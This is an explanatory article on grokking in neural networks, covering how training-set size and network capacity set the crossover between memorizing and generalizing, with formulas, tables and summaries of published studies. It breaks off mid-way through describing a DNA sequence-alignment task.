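# How dataset size sets the crossover between memorizing and generalizing in neural networks

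## Memorizing, generalizing and the delay between them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. A network can often achieve this either by memorizing, which means storing the individual answers, or by generalizing, which means computing the rule behind them. Only the generalizing solution also works on cases outside the training data. The number of training examples affects which solution the network reaches, because each additional example gives a memorizing solution more to store but does not change the rule. Networks tend to memorize when they have very few examples and to generalize when they have very many. Researchers have defined the crossover between these extremes in several ways, and the definitions do not all give the same dataset size.

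### Addition modulo 113

A standard example is addition modulo 113, which uses the whole numbers from 0 to 112 and starts again from 0 when a sum reaches 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, one for each ordered pair of numbers. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network that underlies today's language models, on 30 per cent of the sums, or about 3,830, leaving about 8,940 for testing. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 6 comes after 5, so it has to learn any structure from the sums themselves.

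Memorizing here amounts to storing a lookup table with 3,830 entries. The rule is far more compact. Nanda and colleagues analyzed their trained networks and found that the networks turn each number into a rotation around a circle and combine the two rotations. Since a full turn leads back to the start, the sum automatically wraps around at 113. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one solution. A network can contain both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, and its answers then depend on the strength of each.

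### What the curves measure

For each pair of numbers, the network outputs 113 values called logits, one for each candidate answer. The candidate with the largest logit is the network's answer. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Researchers measure it separately on the training examples (training accuracy) and on the held-out examples (test accuracy, or validation accuracy in some papers). Random guessing gives an accuracy of just under 1 per cent.

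Accuracy does not register how clearly the right answer wins, so training works on a finer measure, the cross-entropy loss. For one example with correct answer c and logits o(y), it is

loss = −log [ exp(o(c)) / Σ exp(o(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all 113 candidates. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, and the training loss is the average over the D training examples. Suppose the correct logit exceeds each of the other 112 by the same margin m. The loss is then log(1 + 112e^(−m)), which comes to 4.73 at m = 0, about 0.005 at m = 10 and about 0.0000002 at m = 20. Any positive margin already gives the right answer, yet the loss keeps falling as the logits grow. Confident mistakes are expensive by the same formula: a network with a very large logit on a wrong answer can have a loss far above 4.73.

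One training step computes the loss on a batch of examples and moves the weights slightly in a direction that lowers it. The learning rate (η) sets the size of the move. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Nanda and colleagues put every training sum into every batch, so each of their epochs is one step. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) mostly used batches of up to 512 equations. With batches of 512, a training set of 4,656 equations (half the table for division modulo 97) takes nine or ten steps per epoch. The distinction matters when dataset size varies, because doubling the dataset at a fixed batch size doubles the steps per epoch. A learning time that stays constant in steps therefore halves when measured in epochs.

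The weight norm, ‖θ‖, measures the overall size of the weights: it is the square root of the sum of their squares. Larger weights generally produce larger logits, so the cross-entropy loss pushes the norm up even after every training answer is right. Weight decay (λ) is a constant pull in the opposite direction. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the two forces as one quantity to minimize:

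total loss = cross-entropy loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

Nanda and colleagues used the AdamW training algorithm with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. At each step, AdamW's weight decay shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ, here 0.1%. Over a thousand steps, this would remove almost two thirds of any weight that the cross-entropy loss did nothing to maintain.

### The shape of a grokking run

In Nanda and colleagues' training runs, training accuracy soon reaches 100 per cent and training loss drops towards zero, while test accuracy stays low and test loss stays high. By ordinary standards the network has overfitted, and there is little reason to keep training it. Accuracy then barely changes for thousands of epochs. Around epoch 10,000, test loss falls steeply and test accuracy climbs to nearly 100 per cent. Generalization that arrives long after the network has fitted its training data is called grokking.

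Power and colleagues, who first described the effect, gave a more extreme example for division modulo 97, leaving out weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took close to a million steps to reach that level. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, probably because growing logits made the wrong answers on unseen cases increasingly confident.

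Nanda and colleagues divide their main run into memorization (up to epoch 1,400), circuit formation (up to epoch 9,400) and cleanup (up to epoch 14,000). As the generalizing circuit forms, the weight norm falls smoothly while training and test loss stay flat. The norm then falls sharply during cleanup, when weight decay removes the rest of the memorizing circuit and test accuracy jumps. The network therefore begins to learn the rule well before test accuracy jumps.

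Three durations describe such a run. The generalization time is the training time needed to reach high accuracy on unseen examples; Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, use a threshold of 99 per cent. The memorization time is the time needed to fit the examples by storing them. Song and Ye measure it on a dataset of the same size with random labels, where there is no rule to find, because in an ordinary run the generalizing circuit may already contribute to the training accuracy. The grokking delay is the generalization time minus the time at which the network fitted its actual training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the same name for the ratio of those two times, so the delay in the division example above is nearly a million steps as a difference and roughly a thousand as a ratio.

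### Answers from the weights and answers from the context

A second line of experiments studies the same choice in a different form. In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) draw K random items and assign one of two labels to each at random. A training sequence shows a transformer N of these items with their labels, 100 in the usual set-up, and then repeats one of the N items without its label, which the network has to supply. If the network has stored the labels of all K items in its weights, it can recall the right one, which is called in-weights learning. It can also find the earlier copy of the item in the sequence and read the label next to it. This is in-context learning, and it works just as well for items that never occurred in training. To tell which solution the network has learned, Nguyen and Reddy test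 it on sequences of new items, which it can solve only from the context, and on sequences whose final item has no earlier copy, which it can solve only from its weights.

Other experiments replace the item-label pairs with whole tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a general version of this setup, in which the researcher draws K tasks from a wide distribution and generates all training sequences from those K. A memorizing network treats a new sequence as coming from one of the K tasks it has stored, while a generalizing network allows for any task in the distribution. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026), the tasks are Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A network can memorize by recognizing which of the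 K chains produced the sequence and retrieving that chain's stored probabilities, or generalize by estimating the probabilities from how often one symbol has followed another in the sequence.

Task diversity, K, plays the role that the number of examples, D, plays in modular addition, because K determines how much the network would have to store, even if it sees millions of sequences. In modular addition, the memorizing and generalizing solutions both fit the training sums perfectly, but with Markov chains the memorizing solution reaches a lower training loss than the best generalizing solution can. This is because recognizing a familiar chain takes fewer symbols than estimating an unfamiliar one.

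### One crossing in time, three thresholds in size

Wurgaft and colleagues draw maps with training time along one axis and task diversity along the other, coloured by which solution the network's behaviour resembles. Such a map has two kinds of crossing. If we follow a single network through training, at fixed K, its behaviour passes from one solution to the other at a crossover time. If we instead compare networks with different K after the same amount of training, the change occurs at a threshold in task diversity.

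During training, a network can move between memorizing and generalizing in either direction. In grokking, it memorizes first and generalizes later. In the in-context experiments, at intermediate values of K, the network often generalizes first and memorizes later, and the disappearance of the generalizing solution is called transience. The delay depends on dataset size as well as the task. On modular addition with enough data, training and test loss fall together with no delay, which is why *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) limits its training set to 20 per cent of the sums modulo 97.

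The thresholds in dataset size are defined by different comparisons. The kinetic threshold is the number of examples or tasks at which memorizing and generalizing take equally long. The network memorizes faster below this threshold and generalizes faster above it. Nguyen and Reddy use this to explain the switch to in-context learning. Anything that changes how fast the network learns one of the two solutions shifts the threshold, even if the network could represent both all along.

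The efficiency threshold, D_crit, is the number of training examples at which the memorizing and generalizing solutions need the same weight norm to give equally confident answers. Varma and colleagues introduced it, arguing that memorizing more answers takes more norm, while the norm needed for the general rule stays the same. As the dataset grows past D_crit, weight decay switches from favouring memorizing to favouring generalizing. The definition does not include how long the network takes to reach the favoured solution.

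The capacity threshold is the number of examples or tasks beyond which the network cannot store them all, no matter how long it trains. Song and Ye measure this storage in bits. Each training sum has 113 possible answers, so storing one answer takes just under 7 bits and storing all 3,830 takes roughly 26,000. A network with less capacity than that cannot memorize them. A network with ample capacity may still generalize first if generalizing is faster.

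These quantities are easy to confuse. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes the critical size of Varma and colleagues as the "mechanistic counterpart" of a coverage threshold measured in its own training runs, although a threshold observed in finite runs also depends on how fast the network learns. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues write that "grokking" begins when a growing dataset fills a model's capacity. They use the word for a threshold in dataset size, whereas Power and colleagues use it for a delay within a single training run.

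### Training budgets and unlimited training

Every measured threshold depends on when the researcher stopped training. Power and colleagues acknowledge this when they refer to the minimal dataset size at which a network generalized "within the allotted optimization budget", which was 100,000 steps in most of their experiments. A threshold measured within such a budget can be higher or lower than the threshold after unlimited training.

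On modular addition, the crossover size measured with a limited training budget tends to be too high. On a dataset slightly larger than D_crit, weight decay should eventually favour the generalizing circuit, because that circuit needs a smaller weight norm. But the network memorizes first, and the time to generalize rises steeply as the dataset shrinks, so the run may stop long before the network generalizes. The researcher then records memorization at a size where the network would have generalized with more training. Varma and colleagues therefore place D_crit well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had demonstrated grokking.

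With Markov chains, a short experiment underestimates the crossover rather than overestimating it. Gibson and colleagues distinguish a kinetic threshold, K₁*, from a higher one, K₂*, which they attribute to limited capacity. Between the two, the network generalizes first because that is faster. It still has room to store all K chains, and storing them gives a lower training loss, so with enough further training it switches to memorizing. A short experiment therefore places the crossover at K₁*, although with unlimited training it would be at K₂*.

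A flat loss curve also doesn't show whether a run has gone on long enough. A network has converged when further training no longer improves it, but according to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the loss can stay almost constant for many steps before it descends, which gives "a false sense of convergence". The long plateau of a grokking run is an example. Gibson and colleagues have the opposite problem near K₂*, where the training loss keeps falling slowly and a network that still generalizes might later memorize. They estimate K₂* by extrapolating from how much longer the change to memorizing takes as K increases.

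## How the time to memorize grows with the number of examples

### Timing memorization with random labels

Researchers time memorization by training a network on random labels, which leave it no rule to learn. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) did this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training pictures in ten categories. Several common image networks fitted the random labels completely or almost completely, while their test accuracy stayed near 10 per cent, the same as random guessing. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

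Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, also varied the number of examples and counted the epochs needed to reach 100 per cent training accuracy. The number of epochs rose with dataset size on real data, and much more steeply when they replaced inputs with random noise. Their explanation is that real examples share patterns, so a new one often adds little that the network has not already learned, but the network has to store each noisy example separately.

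On structured data, however, networks may not memorize answers separately from computing them. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), transformers learned tasks such as four-digit addition from training sets with a small share of wrong answers. The networks eventually memorized the wrong answers but still computed the correct ones internally, and disrupting the computation of the rule also disrupted the memorized answers. Random labels provide no rule to build on, so the time a network takes to memorize them could be longer or shorter than the time the same network needs to memorize answers while also learning a rule.

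The choice of inputs matters too. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, kept the real inputs of addition modulo 113 and gave (a, b) and (b, a) the same random answer, because the true sum does not depend on the order either. The 12,769 pairs then have only 6,441 independent answers. Song and Ye randomize the inputs as well as the answers, so their random examples do not look like arithmetic problems at all. Their control matches the real task in how much there is to store, but not in how much the inputs resemble one another. That may affect the timing: Zhang and colleagues found that networks began to fit random pixels sooner than real pictures with random labels, possibly because random images are easier to tell apart. (Varma and colleagues use random labels for another purpose, to measure how much weight norm memorizing requires.)

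### Dataset size as a share of capacity

Song and Ye's main experiments use division modulo a prime p. Dividing a by b means finding the number that gives a when multiplied by b. Since b cannot be 0, there are p(p − 1) problems, half of which form the training set. The networks are two-layer transformers trained with η = 0.001, λ = 1 and batches of 512. Training also uses dropout, which randomly switches off a fifth of certain internal signals at each step.

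The size of the training set enters their analysis as the number of bits needed to store its answers:

label information = D × log₂(p + 2).

The p + 2 symbols are the p numbers, a division sign and an equals sign. At p = 113, each answer takes 6.85 bits.

To compare this with what a network can hold, Song and Ye adapted a method from Morris and colleagues. They trained networks on random answers and counted the bits stored. Each answer counts for between zero bits, if the network guesses at random, and 6.85 bits, if it predicts the answer with certainty. As the dataset grows, the total rises and then levels off. Across six network sizes, the highest total rose by 0.785 bits for each additional parameter, or weight. Morris and colleagues had found about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style language models. Their networks predicted every symbol in a long random sequence and trained for a million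 steps, whereas Song and Ye's predicted one answer per example and trained with dropout and strong weight decay. The 0.785 figure therefore probably reflects the training procedure as well as the network. It also comes from very small networks, with about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters, but Song and Ye apply it to much larger ones.

The capacity fraction f is the share of the estimated capacity that the dataset takes up. For a network with W parameters,

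f = label information / (0.785 × W).

The capacity threshold is at f = 1.

### An exponential law for memorization time

Song and Ye measured memorization time as the first epoch in which training accuracy on random data reached 99 per cent. They used datasets matched to ten primes from 97 to 139, with 44 network sizes and ten runs for each combination. The results follow the law

T_mem = 12.068 × exp(11.109 f) epochs.

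Each increase of 0.1 in f thus multiplies the memorization time by about three.

A network with 200,000 parameters has an estimated capacity of about 157,000 bits. At p = 113, half of all pairs is 6,328 examples. Storing their answers takes about 43,300 bits, so f is about 0.28 and the predicted memorization time is about 260 epochs. At p = 139, there are 9,591 examples, f is about 0.44, and the predicted time is about 1,530 epochs. A dataset about 50% larger is therefore predicted to take about six times as many epochs to memorize. The predicted increase in training steps is larger, nearly ninefold, because each epoch takes 19 steps instead of 13.

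These predictions do not depend on the estimate of 0.785 bits. If the true capacity were twice as large, every f would halve and the fitted exponent would double, so the predicted times would stay the same. Only the interpretation of f as a share of capacity would change.

Song and Ye suggest that the exponential comes from interference between examples. All examples share the same weights, so a step that improves one answer can disturb others, and repairing them undoes part of the progress. Suppose each of the D stored examples removes a fraction c/W of an attempted step's squared length. The fraction that survives is (1 − c/W)^D, which is close to exp(−cD/W) when c/W is small. If progress slows in proportion, the memorization time grows as exp(cD/W). Setting c = p + 1, the number of wrong answers competing with each right one, gives exponents between 11.6 and 15.4 across the ten primes.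 These are close to the fitted 11.1, but Song and Ye made the comparison after seeing the fit, and the calculation assumes that examples interfere in random, independent directions.

This simple calculation leaves out batch size, which has a large effect. In a separate set of runs, the exponent was 17.6 with batches of 512 and 7.2 when every step used the whole dataset. Much of the slowdown on larger datasets may therefore come from the noise of training on small batches.

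The law is least reliable as f approaches 1. About a quarter of the runs (1,076 of 4,400) had not reached 99 per cent training accuracy after 5,000 epochs, and Song and Ye left them out of the averages. When they allowed up to 30,000 epochs at p = 113, two runs with f = 0.49 took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs, around four times the law's prediction of about 2,700. At f = 0.56, where the law predicts about 6,000 epochs, neither run reached 99 per cent. Memorization can therefore become impractical well before the examples fill the estimated capacity. The absolute times also depend on whether dropout is on when training accuracy is scored. Song and Ye left it on, and switching it off cut the measured times by a factor of two to fourteen.

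When a dataset is far below the network's capacity, enlarging it can reduce the number of epochs needed to memorize it. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained image networks on 3,125 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels. With D pictures, the networks reached 95 per cent training accuracy in roughly 34.7 + 75,000/D epochs, which is about 59 for the smallest dataset and 36 for the largest. An epoch took 29 steps on the smallest dataset and 463 on the largest, so total steps still rose about tenfold, from roughly 1,700 to 17,000. The extra steps per epoch do not fully explain the drop in epochs, because it also occurred when Attri and Guth kept the steps per epoch constant by raising the batch size, along with the learning rate, as the dataset grew.

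Attri and Guth made only one run at each setting. Their networks had millions of parameters to memorize at most 166,000 bits of labels, so f was probably very small, and Song and Ye's law is also nearly flat in that range. In any case, exponential growth is not general. Memorization time grows roughly as K^0.7 in Nguyen and Reddy's in-context task, and linearly with dataset size in image-generating diffusion models.

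### Where memorization and generalization take equally long

A network groks only if it fits its training data before it generalizes. Song and Ye therefore compared the memorization time with a generalization time measured on the real division problems. For this comparison they fitted the memorization law again on the same ten primes, using only networks with f between 0.22 and 2.75. The constants came out differently:

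T_mem = 2.94 × exp(15.5 f)

T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × W^(−1.11).

Both times are in epochs. Each law accounts for about 87 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the measured times (R² of about 0.87). For a network with 200,000 parameters, the laws give the following values.

| Prime | Training examples | f | T_mem, first fit | T_mem, second fit | T_gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 4,656 | 0.20 | 110 | 60 | 135 |
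| 113 | 6,328 | 0.28 | 260 | 210 | 125 |
| 139 | 9,591 | 0.44 | 1,530 | 2,500 | 115 |

Between primes 113 and 139, the generalization time falls by about 9 per cent, while the memorization time rises twelvefold according to the second fit. The two times are equal near prime 107, or about 5,700 examples, which is the kinetic threshold for a network of this size. Counting steps instead of epochs would multiply both times by the same factor, so the threshold would not change.

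A larger network has a smaller f, so it can memorize a larger dataset before it generalizes. But larger networks also generalize faster. In the second fit, the generalization time keeps falling as W grows, while memorization takes at least 2.94 epochs at any network size. For primes above some size, generalization should therefore come first in every network.

To find that prime, let x = 15.5 f, which means that W equals 15.5 × label information / (0.785x). Substituting this into the generalization law, setting the two times equal and taking logarithms gives

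x − 1.11 ln x = R(p),

where R(p) collects everything that depends on the prime but not on the network's size. The left side is smallest at x = 1.11, where it is about 0.99. R(p) falls as the prime grows, from about 2.1 at p = 113 to 1.5 at p = 139. It reaches 0.99 at p ≈ 168, and for larger primes the equation has no solution. The laws therefore predict that no network of any size will grok consistently beyond a prime of about 168.

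At this critical prime, the two curves touch at about 1.8 million parameters, where both times are about nine epochs. The capacity fraction there is only 0.07, well below the range Song and Ye used for the fit. When they repeated the calculation on random resamples of the ten primes, 95 per cent of the results fell between 149 and 193.

### Tests of the prediction

Song and Ye count a network size as grokking consistently if all ten runs generalize later than they fit the training data. At p = 113, networks with roughly 140,000 to 155,000 parameters met this criterion with minimum delays of only two or three epochs, compared with thousands in the runs of Nanda and colleagues.

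Across the ten original primes, the size of the smallest network that consistently grokked rose with the network size at which the two measured times cross, with a rank correlation of 0.988. This crossing predicted the smallest size better than the capacity threshold did, which suggests that speed matters as well as capacity. But the predicted size was typically about 48 per cent too large. For a fixed network, the same error makes the predicted threshold in dataset size too low. At p = 127, a network with about 215,000 parameters still grokked in all ten runs on 8,001 examples, although the fitted laws put its threshold at around 6,000.

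Song and Ye also tested primes above 139, which they had not used in the fit. The range of network sizes that grokked consistently narrowed as predicted, but it did not end at 168. Three network sizes still grokked consistently at 173, as did one at 181 and one at 191. At 193, 197 and 199, no size they tried grokked consistently.

Even at those primes, some individual runs had a delay. At 197, eight of ten runs with a 3.3-million-parameter network generalized one or two epochs after fitting the training data, and the other two had no delay. The first five runs all had a delay, so this network would have counted as grokking consistently if Song and Ye had stopped there. They also measured both times directly at six primes from 173 to 197. The curves still crossed at all six, although the fitted laws predict no crossing there. The evidence supports a shrinking region of consistent grokking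 better than a sharp end at 168.

A larger prime also adds symbols to the vocabulary and possible answers to each problem, so comparing primes does not isolate the effect of dataset size. Song and Ye came closer to isolating it by keeping the prime at 197 and training on a smaller share of the pairs. With half of the pairs (19,306 examples), the smallest network that grokked in all five of its runs had 3.3 million parameters. That size fell to about 760,000 parameters with 40 per cent of the pairs, about 210,000 with 30 per cent and about 110,000 with 25 per cent. With fewer examples, much smaller networks could memorize before they generalized, as the laws predict.

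However, the size of the error changes with the training share. In runs on five smaller primes, when Song and Ye trained on 30 per cent of the pairs, the smallest network that grokked consistently was typically 55 per cent smaller than predicted. When they trained on 70 per cent, it was 9 per cent smaller, although only two primes gave a usable comparison. The laws would need a separate correction for each training share to predict an exact threshold.

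The generalization time is also harder to isolate than the memorization time. Random labels leave no rule to learn, but Song and Ye had no dataset that prevented memorization. Their networks were probably memorizing answers while they learned to divide, and any interference between memorizing and learning the rule would have affected the measured generalization time.

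## How the time to generalize depends on the number of examples

The usual argument for a crossover assumes that more data slows memorization but not generalization. In most tasks researchers have timed, generalization gets faster as the dataset grows. There are exceptions, but which tasks count as exceptions depends partly on whether time is measured in steps or epochs.

### The steep rise on small datasets

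Power and colleagues measured how training time depends on dataset size using a table of permutations. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and carrying out two rearrangements in a row gives a result that is also one of the 120, so the full table of pairs has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. They trained networks on different shares of this table for up to 500,000 steps, with seven runs per share, and recorded the median number of steps to reach 99 per cent test accuracy. When the share was between 25 and 30 per cent, removing 1 per cent of the table (144 entries) from the training data raised the median time by 40 to 50 per cent. Reducing the share from 30 to 25 per cent therefore made the training set a sixth smaller and multiplied the median time by between five and eight.

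The time needed to fit the training data changed far less. It stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall slightly as the dataset shrank. The longer delay on small datasets therefore came almost entirely from slower generalization.

Power and colleagues saw a similar, roughly exponential rise in the time to generalize on every operation that their networks learned. On some operations, the networks did not generalize within the training budget at any dataset size. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they failed even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

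These times are in steps, with batches of 512. An epoch takes about seven steps at 25 per cent of the table and about eight at 30 per cent, so the rise would be slightly steeper if measured in epochs.

### When the data no longer determine the rule

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Towards Understanding Grokking* that the time to generalize becomes infinite at a critical training set size, below which the training data do not determine the rule. If the time instead rose exponentially as the training set shrank, it would be finite at every size.

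Their simplest case is ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. The network assigns each number i an adjustable vector Eᵢ, adds the two vectors for a problem, and passes the result to a decoder, which produces the answer. Since a + b and b + a count as the same problem, there are 55 problems in all. Suppose that the training set contains both 6 + 8 and 5 + 9. If the decoder gives different outputs for different inputs, it can answer both correctly only if

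E₆ + E₈ = E₅ + E₉.

Every pair of training problems with the same answer adds an equation like this one. With enough equations, the ten vectors must lie at equal intervals along a straight line. An unseen problem then produces the same summed vector as any training problem with the same answer, so the decoder decodes it correctly. With too few equations, many other arrangements also fit the training data, and most of them fail on unseen problems.

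Liu and colleagues calculated that the training data begin to determine the straight line when they include about 40 per cent of the problems, or 22 of the 55. The networks they trained changed behaviour at about the same point.

The theory also predicts the time. Liu and colleagues treat training as gradient descent on the squared errors in these equations. The errors then break up into independent patterns, each of which shrinks as exp(−μt) at its own rate μ. The slowest pattern determines how long the line takes to form:

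steps ≈ 1/(η μ_min).

As the training set shrinks towards the critical size, μ_min falls to zero and the time to generalize diverges. Above the critical size, μ_min rises on average with the number of examples, so generalization gets faster. The times measured in real networks followed this trend only roughly, perhaps because the theory leaves out the training of the decoder.

This critical size differs from the three thresholds defined earlier because it depends on whether the examples contain enough information to determine the rule, and not on a comparison with memorizing. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) proves a related result for two-layer networks. For addition modulo M, which has M² possible sums, a random sample on the order of M log M sums is enough to preserve the features that generalize. Doubling M from 71 to 142 multiplies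 the required number of examples by about 2.3, while the number of possible sums quadruples. The paper's experiments closely matched this prediction. However, the result concerns whether a network can generalize, not how long it takes.

### A linear model with a known delay

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, analyzed a model simple enough to solve. Each input x is a list of d independent random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1. A fixed "teacher" multiplies these numbers by d weights and adds up the results to give the correct answer. A "student" of the same form learns from D examples. The behaviour depends mainly on the ratio

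r = d/D.

Let v be the difference between the student's weights and the teacher's. The student's error on an input is v·x, and the average squared errors are

training loss = vᵀΣv

test loss = vᵀv.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue ν of each one is the variance of the training inputs along it. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so Σ does not appear in the test loss.

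Gradient descent shrinks the part of v along each eigenvector as exp(−2ηνt). If v starts out equally large in every direction, the losses are approximately

training loss ≈ average of ν exp(−4ηνt)

test loss ≈ average of exp(−4ηνt),

where both averages run over the eigenvalues. If the training inputs hardly vary in some direction, then ν is small there, and the student learns the teacher's weight in that direction very slowly. The error barely affects the training loss, because the loss multiplies it by ν, but it counts in full on new inputs.

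Small eigenvalues arise by chance when there are few examples per dimension. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but a limited sample varies more than that in some directions and less in others. When d and D are large and r is below 1, the eigenvalues spread from (1 − √r)² to (1 + √r)², according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. At r = 0.1 the range is 0.47 to 1.73, but at r = 0.9 it is 0.0026 to 3.8.

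Late in training, only the smallest eigenvalues still matter. Both losses then fall at about the same exponential rate, 4η(1 − √r)², but the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − √r)². Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a fixed tolerance, so accuracy reaches 95 per cent when the loss falls to a certain value. The delay is the extra time that the test loss needs to reach this value:

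delay ≈ log[1/(1 − √r)²] / [4η(1 − √r)²] = log[1/(1 − √r)] / [2η(1 − √r)²].

The following values use d = 1,000 and η = 0.01, as in Levi and colleagues' simulations, which agreed well with their theory.

| r | Examples | Smallest eigenvalue | Delay | Delay in steps at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.41/η | 41 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.086 | 7.2/η | 720 |
| 0.9 | 1,111 | 0.0026 | 564/η | 56,400 |

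Cutting the number of examples from 2,000 to 1,111 makes the delay almost 80 times as long. With fewer examples than dimensions, some eigenvalues are exactly zero. The student can still fit the training data, but a fraction 1 − 1/r of the initial test loss never disappears (a third at r = 1.5).

The formula gives only the delay, but the generalization time also falls as examples are added, because the slowest rate rises. For the same reason, once D exceeds d, extra examples speed up the final stage of fitting the training data. In the random-label experiments, by contrast, memorizing more examples took more steps.

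The linear student has no separate memorizing and generalizing circuits. Levi and colleagues argue that its sudden rise in accuracy is an artefact of the tolerance, because both losses cross it smoothly. So a delay that grows steeply on small datasets is not by itself evidence that two solutions are competing.

### Two further linear models

How sharply the delay grows near a critical size depends on the model. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2025) studies a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy loss. The inputs form two clusters that differ along one axis and contain only noise along d others. The critical size is 2d examples. With fewer, the classifier can almost certainly separate the training labels using the noise alone, and its test accuracy never becomes perfect. With more, it eventually generalizes perfectly. But just above 2d, the classifier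 can stay near the overfitted solution for a long time because the noise comes close to separating the labels.

Beck and colleagues also solved a simplified version with only two data points. In units where the noise has size 1, the weight that the classifier finally gives to the noise is

log[1/(1 − 2r)] / [2(1 − r)].

This is 2.1 at r = 0.45, 3.8 at r = 0.49 and 6.2 at r = 0.499, so moving ten times closer to the critical point adds only about 2.3. In the regression model, moving ten times closer to r = 1 multiplies the delay by more than a hundred. Beck and colleagues describe both divergences as logarithmic, but the delay in the regression model also contains an inverse square, which has a much larger effect. Their logarithm describes a weight rather than a time. The grokking time in their simplified model becomes infinite only if the noise also grows without limit.

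In a third linear model, the number of examples has almost no effect on the generalization time. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, added weight decay to linear regression with more weights than examples. The training data then constrain only D of the d directions in which the weights can vary, and gradient descent fits these quickly. In the other directions, the random starting weights disappear only through weight decay, which removes a fraction ηλ of them at each step. For normally distributed inputs and starting weights of variance 1, Xu and colleagues prove that with high probability the generalization time is at least

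log[(1 − D/d)/(8ε)] / (2.02 ηλ),

where ε is the test loss that counts as success. With their default settings (d = 1,000, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01), this is about 12,000 steps for 100 examples and 9,100 for 500. Five times as much data lowers the bound by only a quarter, whereas doubling the weight decay halves it. In their simulations, smaller datasets did have longer delays, but mainly because the student fitted the training data sooner.

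The experimental set-up partly explains why examples matter so little. In these simulations, a student with all its weights at zero would have a test loss of about 0.001, already below the target of 0.01. Generalizing therefore requires little more than erasing the starting weights, and the training examples do not help with that.

All three linear models use the whole training set at every step, so steps and epochs are the same.

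### Critical data size in small language models

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, looked for similar behaviour in text. They define the critical data size as the smallest training set on which a network both fits the training data and reaches its best attainable test accuracy. They distinguish this threshold, which is observed in finite training runs, from the critical size of Varma and colleagues, which is defined by comparing two circuits.

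In the first experiment, a one-layer transformer was trained on addition modulo 113, using the full training set at every step. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, test accuracy stayed below 50 per cent. At the critical size, around 2,000 examples, the network took about 3,500 steps to reach 100 per cent test accuracy, and with much larger datasets it took about 500. It fitted the training data within about 500 steps at every size.

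Zhu and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, using up to 21,072 reviews. Small networks do not normally grok on such data. To induce grokking, they multiplied all the starting weights by ten and used weak weight decay (λ = 0.01), a method adapted from *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022). Test accuracy stayed near chance, 50 per cent, and then jumped to about 87 per cent after about 350,000 steps.

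As the number of reviews grew, the transition from memorizing to generalizing was more gradual than in modular addition. Test accuracy was about 67 per cent with the smallest datasets and about 80 per cent with larger ones. Above the critical dataset size, the time to generalize levelled off at around 400,000 steps.

The inflated starting weights may explain this plateau. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, weight decay removes 0.001 per cent of each weight per step, so shrinking the weights tenfold takes about 230,000 steps. This is a large part of the observed time and does not depend on the number of reviews. The plateau may therefore have the same cause as the nearly constant time in Xu and colleagues' regression.

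Zhu and colleagues also trained on Yelp reviews, a much larger dataset with 352,232 training examples. They could produce a clear delay in generalization only by cutting the dataset to about a tenth of its size. On larger portions, training and test accuracy rose together. The number of steps needed to generalize first increased with dataset size and then fell. Generalization also shifted from slow to fast on an instruction-following dataset of 6,500 examples, though the training curves were much noisier.

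In the IMDB experiments, larger networks needed more reviews to reach the same accuracy. Larger language models usually need less data to reach a given loss, so this result may be specific to the unusual training set-up. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the simplified set-up makes real language tasks unusually hard.

### A task with an intermediate optimum

In all these studies, more data either sped up generalization or, past a certain size, left its timing roughly unchanged. But Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, found a task on which more data eventually slows generalization.

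The task comes from the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, a standard method for aligning two DNA sequences. Each problem consists of two strings of five letters, drawn from A, C, G and T, and the answer is a 6 × 6 matrix of scores. The first row and the first column run 0, −5, −10 and so on down to −25. Every other entry is the largest of three numbers:

- the entry diagonally up and to the left, plus 5 if the two corresponding letters match or minus 4 if they do not
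- the entry above, minus 5
- the entry to the left, minus 5.

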